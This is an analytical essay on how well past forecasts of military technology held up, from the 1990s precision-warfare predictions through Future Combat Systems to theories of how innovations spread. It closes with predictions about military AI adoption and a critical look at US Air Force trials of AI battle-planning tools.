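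*Crack in the Foundation* (McMaster 2003) quotes his bolder prediction, from January 1995, that it would soon be possible to "see and understand everything on the battlefield". In late 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth".

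That year such ideas became official policy in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2010*, which forecast a tenfold improvement in lethality. Armies had usually gathered large forces in one place before a major attack, but according to the document, scattered American units should be able to achieve the same "massed effects" by 2010 with fewer weapons and less delay. Some advocates concluded that the United States could cut its combat forces and spend the savings on research and new equipment.

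The forecasts came with reservations. Owens conceded that war would stay chaotic and said his system would reduce uncertainty without eliminating it. *Joint Vision 2010* warned that the technology would help less in cities and jungles, and that many missions would still require troops to occupy ground. A lenient reader could therefore judge both forecasts largely right.

But the military acted more on the promises than on the reservations. McMaster reports that the Army redesigned its heavy division with a quarter fewer close-combat formations. It then "validated" the design in computer exercises that gave commanders near-perfect intelligence, so long-range rockets and helicopters could make up for the missing formations. McMaster had led one of the attacking cavalry troops at 73 Easting, and Biddle advised him on the paper, so their criticisms of the 1990s forecasts aren't fully independent.

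### Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian attacks on the Albanians of Kosovo. Many Western officials expected the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to give in within days, but he held out for 78 days. NATO lost nobody in combat, a remarkable result by the standards of earlier wars. But Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo during the bombing, and aircraft struggled to find the small units responsible.

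Serbian troops hid their vehicles and put out decoys. At the end of the war the Pentagon estimated that air strikes had destroyed about 120 tanks. Investigators on the ground found the wrecks of only 26 tanks and self-propelled guns, although NATO argued that the Serbs had hauled others away and settled on a figure of 93 tanks hit. In May American bombs landed where planners had aimed them but struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency. McMaster argues that more precise weapons need more precise intelligence, so better accuracy can increase the harm from not knowing enough.

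The 2001 campaign in Afghanistan fitted the forecasts better. A few hundred American special forces troops and intelligence officers directed air strikes for local allies, who took Kabul five weeks after the bombing began. Owens (2001), in *Military Power in the 21st Century*, noted an apparent consensus that the American military had organized itself optimally for new kinds of war. Biddle's study of the campaign was more cautious, concluding, according to *Twenty-First Century Intelligence*, that some aspects of warfare had arguably changed fundamentally but others certainly hadn't.

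The fighting in the Shah-i-Kot valley shows why he was cautious. In March 2002 American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters there after drones, aircraft and satellites had searched the area intensively. Biddle found that the search had located fewer than half of the enemy positions before troops ran into them, even though the valley should have been a good place for sensors because it was only about ten kilometers across and had little vegetation.

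The forecasts fared best in the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Four coalition divisions defeated 23 Iraqi ones and took Baghdad in three weeks. About 170 American and British troops died before President George W. Bush declared major combat over on May 1. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the operation demonstrated "a new American way of war".

Commanders had much better information than in 1991, but mainly about their own side. McMaster credits digital maps with showing where friendly units were and letting them keep moving through blinding sandstorms. Information about the enemy was much less complete. On April 2 an American battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates southwest of Baghdad. Its commander was warned that one Iraqi brigade was coming to retake it, but three attacked that night. The battalion beat them with few losses, which suggests that it didn't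 need dominant knowledge to win.

In 2007 Biddle published a study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq based on 176 interviews with participants from both sides. He concluded that Iraqi weaknesses may have been as necessary as the speed, precision and situational awareness that many people credited with keeping coalition casualties low and preventing Iraq from wrecking its oil fields and bridges. Saddam Hussein feared a coup, for instance, and kept his best divisions out of Baghdad, where attackers would have had the most trouble finding them. Iraqi troops had also prepared only a small share of the wells in the main southern oil field for demolition, so a slower advance might have saved most of the field too.

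StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2003) reports that an Army War College study estimated coalition casualties would have been five to ten times higher, or more, without precision weapons, good reconnaissance and protective equipment, but found that Iraq would still have lost. That fits Biddle's account of 1991, in which advanced weapons and a poorly prepared enemy together allowed the coalition to win with few casualties. The 2003 war in Iraq gives little reason to think that an equally small force could defeat a better opponent with similarly low casualties.

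The forecast that small forces would win quickly held up worst after the Iraqi and Afghan governments fell. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, told Congress that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called such estimates "wildly off the mark." An insurgency began within months of the invasion. The United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq at the peak in 2007, and it lost nearly 4,500 service members in the war, most of them after the fall of Baghdad. In Afghanistan, American forces grew to about 100,000 at their peak, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last of them were withdrawing.

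Sensors could detect a car but often couldn't show whether the driver was an insurgent, while insurgents could watch American patrols from any window. McMaster found that the same pattern had occurred in Mogadishu in 1993. Spies working for a Somali warlord observed American troops at all their bases, so the side with almost no technology had the better information. *Joint Vision 2010* came out three years later and could have taken the problem more seriously.

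### What precision strike did change

Defenders of the 1990s forecasts can reply that critics blame a way of fighting for failures of policy. Precision bombing didn't require the United States to occupy Iraq or disband its army. The change was large if judged only by how American forces fared against much weaker conventional ones. NATO lost no one in combat during its air campaign over Kosovo, which had hardly any precedent, and a government with an old-fashioned army could no longer count on inflicting heavy losses on an American attacker.

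The reactions of other great powers are better evidence, because their own security was at stake. China rewrote its military strategy in 1993, after watching the Gulf War, to prepare for local wars under "high-technology" conditions. It later built long-range missiles that threaten American bases and carriers, and from 2015 it replaced its seven military regions with five joint commands. Russia began replacing its mass-mobilization army with smaller, more permanent brigades in 2008. Both governments had other motives. Xi Jinping wanted firmer political control, and Russia's forces had just performed badly in Georgia. But reorganizing a large army is expensive and provokes opposition, so governments rarely do it just because an idea is fashionable.

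I would not call this a full vindication of the forecasts, and neither did some early believers. Krepinevich, who had helped start the American debate, warned in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology) that it would be easy to conclude too much from a series of stunning American operations. Russia reorganized its army around the apparent lessons of precision warfare and still failed to take Kyiv in 2022. The defenders' case is strongest for wars between unequal opponents, but Owens had promised an edge over any opponent.

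### Future Combat Systems

The US Army's largest attempt to act on the forecasts was Future Combat Systems. In 1999 Shinseki had said the Army should be able to send a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. An Abrams tank weighs about 70 tons, too much for most transport planes, so the program's designers aimed for vehicles of about 20 tons, connected by a wireless network to drones, ground robots, sensors and missiles. The vehicles would have thin armor, but crews were supposed to find the enemy through the network and destroy him before he could shoot.

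RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* describes the program as the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. Its design depended directly on dominant knowledge, because a crew ambushed at short range by an enemy it hadn't seen would have little to protect it. The design also depended on dozens of immature technologies working together.

Full development started in 2003 with an estimated total cost of about $92 billion, which rose to around $160 billion within a few years. The vehicle designs got heavier as engineers added protection, which undermined the plan to move them in ordinary transport planes. Meanwhile, roadside bombs in Iraq were destroying lightly armored vehicles, and the Pentagon rushed to buy thousands of heavy mine-resistant trucks.

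Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in April 2009. He said the idea that better information could compensate for less armor didn't reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon ended the whole program that June, after the Army had spent between $18 billion and $20 billion. A few pieces moved to follow-on programs, but by early 2011 the Army had dropped the missile launcher, the small drone and the ground sensors, and kept little besides a small tracked robot and equipment for connecting vehicles to a network.

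The Army had at least kept its Abrams tanks while it waited for the replacement. The British army between the wars had neglected the infantry and artillery methods it later needed, and it suffered in North Africa as a result. The American failure wasted money and about a decade of work on new vehicles, but it did not lead to any defeats in battle.

### O'Hanlon's 29 technologies

Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, had doubted the revolution from the start. Its advocates often cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and suggested that other military technologies were starting to improve as fast. In a book published in 2000, he tested that claim by forecasting the progress of 29 technologies up to 2020. He drew on the scientific literature, weapons laboratories and basic physics. For example, light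 and most radio waves don't travel far through water, so he doubted that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, as some enthusiasts expected.

O'Hanlon graded his own forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018). He called progress "moderate" if it brought improvements of up to a few tens of percent, "high" if it brought improvements of roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" if it would let a force do important things on the battlefield that it previously couldn't attempt.

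| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | O'Hanlon's grade in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | Computer hardware and software | Both revolutionary |
| High | Robotics, chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communications, laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons, biological weapons | Robotics revolutionary, the other seven moderate |
| Moderate | 19 others, including armor, ships, jet engines, sonar, missiles and radar | 17 moderate, missiles and radar high |

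O'Hanlon concludes that his caution was justified, and on the main question it was. But by his own table, he was right about 19 of 29 technologies, while predicting "moderate" progress for every one would have been right for 24. None of the eight technologies he expected to make high progress did so. The uniform forecast would have missed computers and robotics, however, which mattered more than most of the others combined. The count is of little use to a defense minister because it gives explosives the same weight as software.

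His mistake about robotics is the most relevant one for AI. He had looked at technologies one at a time, but robots improved because processors, sensors and other components got smaller and better together. American forces hunting al-Qaeda also had an urgent reason to arm drones and find new uses for them. He found it hardest to predict what combinations of technologies would do and how organizations would respond to them.

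O'Hanlon also failed to anticipate how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them, and he thinks this may have been the most consequential change. Owens had considered this danger in 1995, but argued that military computers and communications were becoming less susceptible to attack and that a damaged network would degrade slowly instead of collapsing. O'Hanlon thinks armed forces instead built weaknesses into nearly everything they operated, although only a war between major powers would show how serious those weaknesses are.

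In 2018 he thought that AI, robotics and cyberattacks might make the next two decades somewhat more revolutionary than the previous two. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026) reports that by August 2026, after the wars in Ukraine and Iran, he was discussing a "close fight revolution" but still doubted that drones could replace maneuver.

### Why AI forecasts missed in the other direction

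Forecasters of AI itself have lately made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

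Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of his forecasting panel, but models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

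Todd's result is hard to dismiss because so many different groups erred in the same direction, even though he scored his own forecasts along with the others and a year and a half is a short period.

This record is consistent with the one from the 1990s, because Todd mostly scored predictions of what a technology could do, while Owens and Fogleman were predicting what war would be like. Someone can forecast a technology accurately and still be wrong about its effect on war. O'Hanlon notes that a chip held about 10 million transistors in 2000 and more than a billion by 2015. Anyone who had predicted that computers would keep improving rapidly would have been right, but would have learned almost nothing about who would win in Iraq or Afghanistan. Before a better computer can change a war, soldiers have to receive it, trust it and change how they fight, and the enemy can respond in the meantime.

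Todd found a similar gap outside the military. He and most other forecasters greatly underestimated the models, but their forecasts of the economic effects have been roughly right so far. They expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point, and there haven't been any.

Both sides of the debate about military AI can misuse these records. Rapid progress on mathematics problems doesn't show that armies will soon fight differently. But skeptics can't assume AI will disappoint, as several of the sensors and weapons O'Hanlon assessed did. In 2000 he doubted that a new version of Windows on a faster computer could drive a military revolution. His doubt was reasonable when software mostly stored and moved information, but it is a weaker argument against software that can plan and write other software.

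A forecast can also look wrong for years before it starts to come true. Fogleman's claim that the United States would be able to target anything that moved looked wrong in Baghdad in 2006, when American troops couldn't find the people planting bombs beside the roads they used. By 2025, the end of the period he had named, drones over Ukraine could spot much of what moved near the front, but both sides had them, and many were cheap enough for a volunteer group to buy.

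## How fast earlier military innovations spread, and to whom

Nobody can check a forecast about AI and war unless it has a date. One way to choose a date is to look at how long earlier innovations took to go from their first military use to deciding a battle or campaign. This took between two and about seventy years, depending on the innovation and on which events are chosen as the start and end. Some innovations also stayed with a few rich states while others spread widely, so a timetable for the leading states may be wrong for the rest.

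### When to start and stop the clock

For each of four innovations, the table gives a common estimate of how long it took to spread, then a shorter and a longer one that a reasonable historian could defend. The dates for electricity come from *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how armed forces adopted it.

| Innovation | Common count | Lag | Shorter count | Longer count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
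| Tank | The Somme, September 1916, to the German attack on France, May 1940 | 24 years | To Amiens, August 1918: 2 years | To the Soviet encirclement at Stalingrad, November 1942: 26 years |
| Aircraft carrier | Raid from HMS *Furious*, July 1918, to Midway, June 1942 | 24 years | To Taranto, November 1940: 22 years | From the first seaplane raids, 1914, to the American carrier task force of early 1944: 29 years |
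| Guided bomb | German attacks on ships, 1943, to the Gulf War, 1991 | 47 years | From the first laser-guided bombs, 1968, to the Thanh Hoa bridge, 1972: 4 years | To the invasion of Iraq, 2003: 60 years |
| Military electricity | Electric gun firing in the British navy, early 1870s, to central control of the guns on half its battle fleet, 1914 | About 40 years | British naval radio alone, 1900 to 1914: 14 years | To radar and mass production in the Second World War: about 70 years |

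Each end date depends on a judgment about what counts as decisive. At Amiens in 1918, Britain attacked with more than 400 tanks and began the offensives that ended the First World War, but four days later only a handful of them could still fight. Historians who require a tank force to keep fighting for weeks choose 1940 instead. Guided bombs arguably succeeded even sooner after their introduction, since German aircraft used them to sink the Italian battleship *Roma* in September 1943, within two months of their first use.

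Start dates are just as hard to pin down. The operator of the German bomb of 1943 watched it fall and steered it by radio, while the American bomb of 1968 homed in on a spot of laser light. In May 1972 a single raid with laser-guided bombs wrecked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of earlier sorties. The laser-guided bomb took four years to prove effective if it counts as a new invention, and almost thirty if it counts as a better version of the German one. The same problem arises with AI, because one can treat today's language models as a new technology or as a late stage of the technology that learned to label photographs in the early 2010s.

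The figures for the tank and the carrier partly measure how long the world went without a major war. Both are 24 years, largely because both intervals run from one world war to the next. The carrier may have been ready sooner. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes an American exercise in 1929 in which the carrier *Saratoga* achieved complete surprise in a mock strike on the Panama Canal. Three years later, the *Lexington* carried out a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor. The Navy drew cautious conclusions from both exercises. If a Pacific war had begun in 1932, historians might now give the carrier a lag of 14 years.

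If we count from 2017, when the Pentagon launched Project Maven to have software analyze drone video, AI would reach decisive use in 2041 with the tank's lag and in 2064 with the guided bomb's. With the laser-guided bomb's lag, it would have done so in 2021. There is no point in averaging these figures, and it is more useful to ask why some innovations were slow and why some countries never adopted them.

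### Money and organizational change

Michael Horowitz argues in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that how fast an innovation spreads, and to which states, depends mostly on how much money and organizational change it requires. The money required depends mainly on the price of each unit. A technology with civilian uses costs a military less, because companies pay for some of its development. The organizational change needed to use an innovation well can include new training, new career paths and a new idea of what the force is for. The more money or organizational change an innovation requires, the fewer states try to adopt it and the more slowly it spreads. A state that tries will succeed only if it has enough money and flexibility.

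Money is fairly easy to measure. Horowitz measures flexibility with three indicators, according to Grossman's review of the book. The first is how broadly a force defines its mission, which Horowitz judges from internal documents. A broader mission should make it easier to adapt. The second is the share of its budget that a force spends on experiments, with a larger share expected to help. The third is the force's age, counted from the last change of regime or the last major war the country lost, on the theory that old organizations grow rigid.

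Horowitz measures an innovation's spread from its "demonstration point," when a first user shows the world roughly what it can do. For the atomic bomb, that was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states then have to decide whether to copy the innovation, counter it, or seek protection from an ally.

Aircraft carriers are expensive to build and hard to operate. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most countries responded to American carriers by buying submarines and anti-ship missiles instead of building their own carriers. Money alone can't explain this, because the Soviet Union could afford an enormous navy and still failed to master carrier warfare after decades of trying. China had worked on it for two decades by 2018 and was only starting to become competent. Launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet takes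 skills that a navy can't buy along with the ship.

Horowitz's other cases differ in how much money and organizational change they require. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less organizational change, so they favored states that were already strong. Suicide bombing costs little but is hard for an established group to adopt, because the group loses experienced members and must find recruits willing to kill themselves. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did. Horowitz expects cheap innovations to threaten existing powers, and organizationally difficult ones to give the first user a longer lead.

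The suicide bombing case is also where the theory has had its hardest test. Horowitz compared 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones were more likely to adopt the tactic. He measured age by subtracting the year a group was founded from 2006. Andrea and Mauro Gilli object in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity"* (2015) that a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year would then count as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the tactic was already famous. They may have adopted it because of when they formed rather than because they were flexible.

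Gilli and Gilli also argue that groups that didn't adopt suicide bombing may not have wanted to. They added a measure of how many armored vehicles each group's enemy had, since a well-protected enemy gives a group more reason to use suicide bombers. Horowitz's key variable then lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models. But they concluded from their own work on drones that organizational obstacles do slow some innovations.

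Grossman raises a more general problem. Without a clear definition of organizational capacity, analysts may conclude that a state had it just because the state succeeded. Old organizations may also have survived because they adapt well. These objections make the theory less useful for predicting which particular state will adopt an innovation, but I think its two questions about what an innovation requires are still a good way to compare innovations.

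### Applying the two costs to AI

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies the theory to AI but doesn't give AI a single score. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing hardware, which could limit it to rich countries and companies. Running the finished model takes much less. His example is the Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version that flew itself could look the same from outside, because the difference would be in the software.

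Horowitz therefore describes two possible futures. If military uses of AI closely resemble civilian ones, they will spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. If the most important uses have no civilian counterpart, which may be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, the countries that develop them could keep their lead for longer. Even an ordinary image-recognition program may need extra protection against jamming and deception before an army can rely on it.

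Uses of AI differ even more in how much they disrupt a military's organization. Project Maven was easy for the American military to accept because it helped analysts with a tedious job and didn't threaten any powerful group. Swarms of cheap drones might meet resistance from the pilots who run many air forces, because they could reduce the number of crewed aircraft and with it the pilots' standing. The US Navy's X-47B was an experimental jet drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself. Horowitz thinks such resistance helps explain why the Navy didn't develop it into an armed aircraft. The Navy instead paid for a refueling drone to support crewed fighters. It also had a practical reason, because its fighters were spending many of their flying hours refueling one another.

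### What makes a technology general-purpose

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, think the carrier is the wrong model for AI. In the final version of their study, Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, compare AI with electricity instead. Economists give a general-purpose technology three defining marks:

- It keeps improving for a long time, because it opens up a whole field of research.
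- It has many different uses in many different places. A screw is in almost every machine but does only one kind of job, so it doesn't qualify.
- It pays off fully only when people change other things to suit it.

Factories illustrate the third mark. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with a big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, which let owners rearrange the building around the flow of work. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, but productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, about fifty years after practical generators appeared.

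Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to change armed forces in a similar way, which they call a general-purpose military transformation. The effects are broad because the technology improves many activities a little instead of producing one decisive weapon. Some effects are indirect, because the technology also makes the factories that supply the armed forces more productive. The effects come late because people first have to invent complementary equipment, learn new skills and reorganize.

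### Electrifying armies and navies

Electricity's military uses were more mundane than the weapons people mostly imagined in the late nineteenth century. One magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 electric currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning and make guns as obsolete as the bow. In practice, the French used searchlights to light up Prussian siege works around Paris in 1870 and 1871. Electric firing circuits let one officer on a warship fire all its heavy guns together, and telephones and radio let commanders control forces they couldn't see. During the First World War, British listeners tracked German submarines by their radio messages.

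Even experts missed radio's most important use. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever." Ten years later, British ships could communicate through a patchy global radio network. Radar relies on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz demonstrated in 1888, but it became important only in the Second World War.

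The indirect effect is harder to isolate. Cheap electricity helped American factories build more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined, but the United States also had oil, a large workforce and factories that no enemy could bomb. The argument is still useful because discussions of AI weapons tend to leave out indirect effects. Software that doubled a country's output of artillery shells would strengthen its army even if no soldier ever used AI.

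Electrification was slow partly because it threatened people's authority. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully. A captain at sea had made his own decisions, and radio let officials on shore give him orders. The armed forces also struggled to keep skilled people. Shortly before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills.

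Civilian industry also came to set the technical standards. The US Army ran its coastal forts on direct current while American power companies were moving to alternating current. The Army eventually switched because keeping a separate system had become so expensive. Ding and Dafoe conclude that armed forces gain most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian base of companies, infrastructure and ordinary engineers.

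### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe tested this conclusion by comparing Britain with Russia. Both were great powers in 1914, but Russia didn't match Britain's 1910 output of electricity per person until 1930. Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported critical parts, such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian factories couldn't replace them.

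The consequences showed at Tannenberg in August 1914, where the Germans destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two Russian armies in the campaign had just 25 telephones. Russian units lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russians' marching orders by listening in.

The Russian military invested in electricity by training scientists, subsidizing companies and buying a lot of equipment. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and Japan sent a delegation to study at the Russian mine school in 1877. In 1904 Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. Without a strong civilian industry, a determined military could excel at a few uses of electricity but couldn't spread it through the whole force.

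Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any theory about electricity, so Ding and Dafoe used submarines as a control. Submarines appeared at about the same time and also changed naval war, but they had few civilian uses and needed only a small group of specialists. If poverty or conservative officers had been the main problem, Russia should have fallen equally far behind in submarines.

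Submarines spread faster than electricity. The US Navy acquired the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines there sank 15 during the war. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

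This comparison is clever, but the control is imperfect. Britain sent only about nine submarines to the Baltic, so the count of sinkings there makes the Russians look better than they were. Submarines of the period also ran on batteries and electric motors when submerged. According to the 2021 version of the study, Russia depended on Germany for engines, which became a serious weakness when war broke out. A poor country can also find a few dozen skilled crews more easily than signalers for an army of millions, so general poverty could still explain much of the difference.

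Germany is also an awkward case. It had some of the world's best electrical companies, yet in September 1914 its high command lost touch with its armies on the Marne, and reports from the front sometimes took most of a day to arrive. A strong civilian base may be necessary for full electrification, but it didn't ensure that the German army organized its communications well. Ding and Dafoe themselves caution about the limits of a single case.

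### Do general-purpose technologies level the field?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner, by contrast, expects general-purpose technologies to help laggards catch up more than a technology such as space exploration would. Private companies develop general-purpose technologies and sell them widely, and a country can start using them without a huge initial investment. Horowitz considers AI likely to help laggards catch up if its military uses stay close to commercial ones.

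Ding and Dafoe answer that an army with one generator isn't electrified. The two sides are partly measuring different things. A militia that uses a downloaded model to translate radio intercepts has adopted AI in Drezner's sense. By Ding and Dafoe's standard, it is still far behind a military that also uses AI to schedule repairs, plan transport, sort intelligence and guide drones. Both sides could be right if access spreads quickly but the full range of uses takes longer to spread.

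How much a single cheap capability matters depends on the war. It is enough for a weak force if it can stop a stronger army from moving. In a long war between large states, a broad range of capabilities and factory output should matter more.

### Why AI may spread faster than electricity

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, the slow early period could last until around the 2050s, about four decades after the early-2010s breakthroughs in deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. They also warn against confusing rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption by the armed forces, which is a fair criticism of many forecasts. But AI has several advantages that electricity lacked.

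The most important difference between AI and earlier military innovations is that AI spreads as software. To electrify a ship, a navy had to install generators, cables and motors, then repeat the work on the next ship. A military can send a new version of a program to thousands of computers in a day, if the computers exist and the network is secure. But many units have old machines, poor connections and data in incompatible formats. Fixing these problems is like rewiring old factories, though replacing computers takes less time than replacing buildings.

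Civilians are also using AI already. The US Navy offered no training in electricity in the 1880s, so Fiske had to get permission to spend a year studying at an electrical company. Many of today's recruits, by contrast, have used chatbots since school. This should shorten basic training, but recruits who can get a summary from a chatbot would still have to learn to recognize when a list of targets is wrong.

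AI can also help produce the other things it needs. A language model can write software to connect two old databases, or draft a training course. If a shortage of such complementary work caused most of electricity's delay, AI's delay should be shorter. AI will help less where the obstacle is an officer who doesn't want to lose authority, as with the Navy's radios. In the 2021 version of their paper, Ding and Dafoe cite some evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity.

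War can speed up reorganization too. At the Battle of Santa Cruz in October 1942, American carriers fought in loose formation with unreliable control of their fighters, and the Navy lost the *Hornet*. It circulated an analysis of such failures in March 1943 and issued new fleet doctrine that summer. By early 1944 it was using groups of carriers in closely coordinated operations, with radar plots and standard procedures that let ships move from one group to another. This took about 15 months, whereas in the twelve years after the 1929 exercise the Navy had not settled how to use its carriers. Jones cautions that the learning depended at first on a few admirals and was never automatic.

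For these reasons, AI's first large military effects seem likely to come before the 2050s, though the whole process may not end until then. Ding and Dafoe's own dates for electricity support this, since British naval radio took 14 years and some other uses took many decades.

### Six predictions for AI

These histories and theories lead to predictions that later evidence could contradict. The dates in them are rough, and several are based on a comparison with naval radio, because navies adopted radio quickly even though the technology was generally slow to spread.

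1. Software that does one task within an existing job will become routine faster than naval radio did. For analyzing drone video, a clock that starts in 2017 gives a deadline of 2031. The prediction fails if the best-funded armed forces are still only experimenting with such tools by then.

2. The first uses to spread widely will fit existing structures. Analysts, planners and maintenance crews should get AI before any military cuts crewed fighters, tanks or ships to pay for it. Intelligence, logistics and staff work should therefore account for more everyday use than autonomous weapons do. A force that gave up a prestigious branch first would contradict this.

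3. Armed forces at peace will reorganize much more slowly than they buy software. Before 2031, none of the major ones will have redesigned most of its combat units and headquarters around AI. A few experimental units, or a new office with "AI" in its name, wouldn't be enough to disprove this.

4. A force in a war it could lose will reorganize sooner. It should create new kinds of unit and change its doctrine within about two years of a serious failure, even if richer forces at peace have better models. If peacetime forces change just as quickly, war matters less than the carrier case suggests.

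5. Single AI tools will reach poor states and armed groups within a few years of their first military use, but a wide range of uses won't. The test is to count how many different tasks a force regularly does with AI. If the laggards match the leaders on that count by 2035, Drezner's view will have done better than Ding and Dafoe's.

6. Among states with similar models, those whose armed forces can draw on many ordinary AI engineers in civilian companies will gain the most. This currently favors the United States over China. In a working paper listed on Ding's *Research* page, he finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between its military and civilian sectors. If China nonetheless puts AI to a wider range of military uses than the United States does, either that measurement or the theory is wrong.

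## Experiments and models of military AI

Only new trials can provide evidence about software that does part of a military staff's thinking. The US Air Force ran several in 2025 and 2026. Its AI tools drafted plans far faster than people did, and in one trial the best tool also made fewer errors. Other researchers have tested how readily people follow a machine's advice, and RAND has analyzed in theory how war might change if human intelligence were no longer a constraint.

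### Human and AI planners in Las Vegas

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosts them in Las Vegas. Six companies and a team of the squadron's programmers get two weeks to build software for one part of the job of an air battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, developers in the second trial first watched crews work without software, then built tools for them. The final demonstrations compared crews that had the tools with crews that didn't.

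| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Software about as error-prone as people |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of human plans viable, 97% for the best AI tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked planning tasks | One assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in that time, by one officer's account | No rate given |

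Matching a weapon to a target can be complicated. One strike may need two weapons on two different aircraft, plus an intelligence aircraft and a data link, according to a battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In the DASH-2 trial, people spent more than five minutes on each plan and the software less than a second, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates as a 400-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, put the gain at sixteen-fold, so the officials were evidently measuring different things.

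Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need about five hours to check the roughly 300 options for each problem. The tools ranked their options, so a crew could check only the first few, but then it would be trusting the ranking. This is roughly what Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted, since generating options quickly created more work for human judgment.

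The errors were also hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude described a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can block the sensor's view of its target. Anyone who knows the weapon would catch this, but a novice might not. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

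The most often quoted result comes from DASH-3, in which crews from the United States, Britain and Canada had to plan air strikes, move aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, by Henley, reports that AI systems weighed risk, fuel, timing and routes in under a minute. It also reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

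That comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. A fair one would compare best with best or average with average. The Air Force organized the trial and also judged the plans. Neither Henley's account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports how many plans the judges scored or whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

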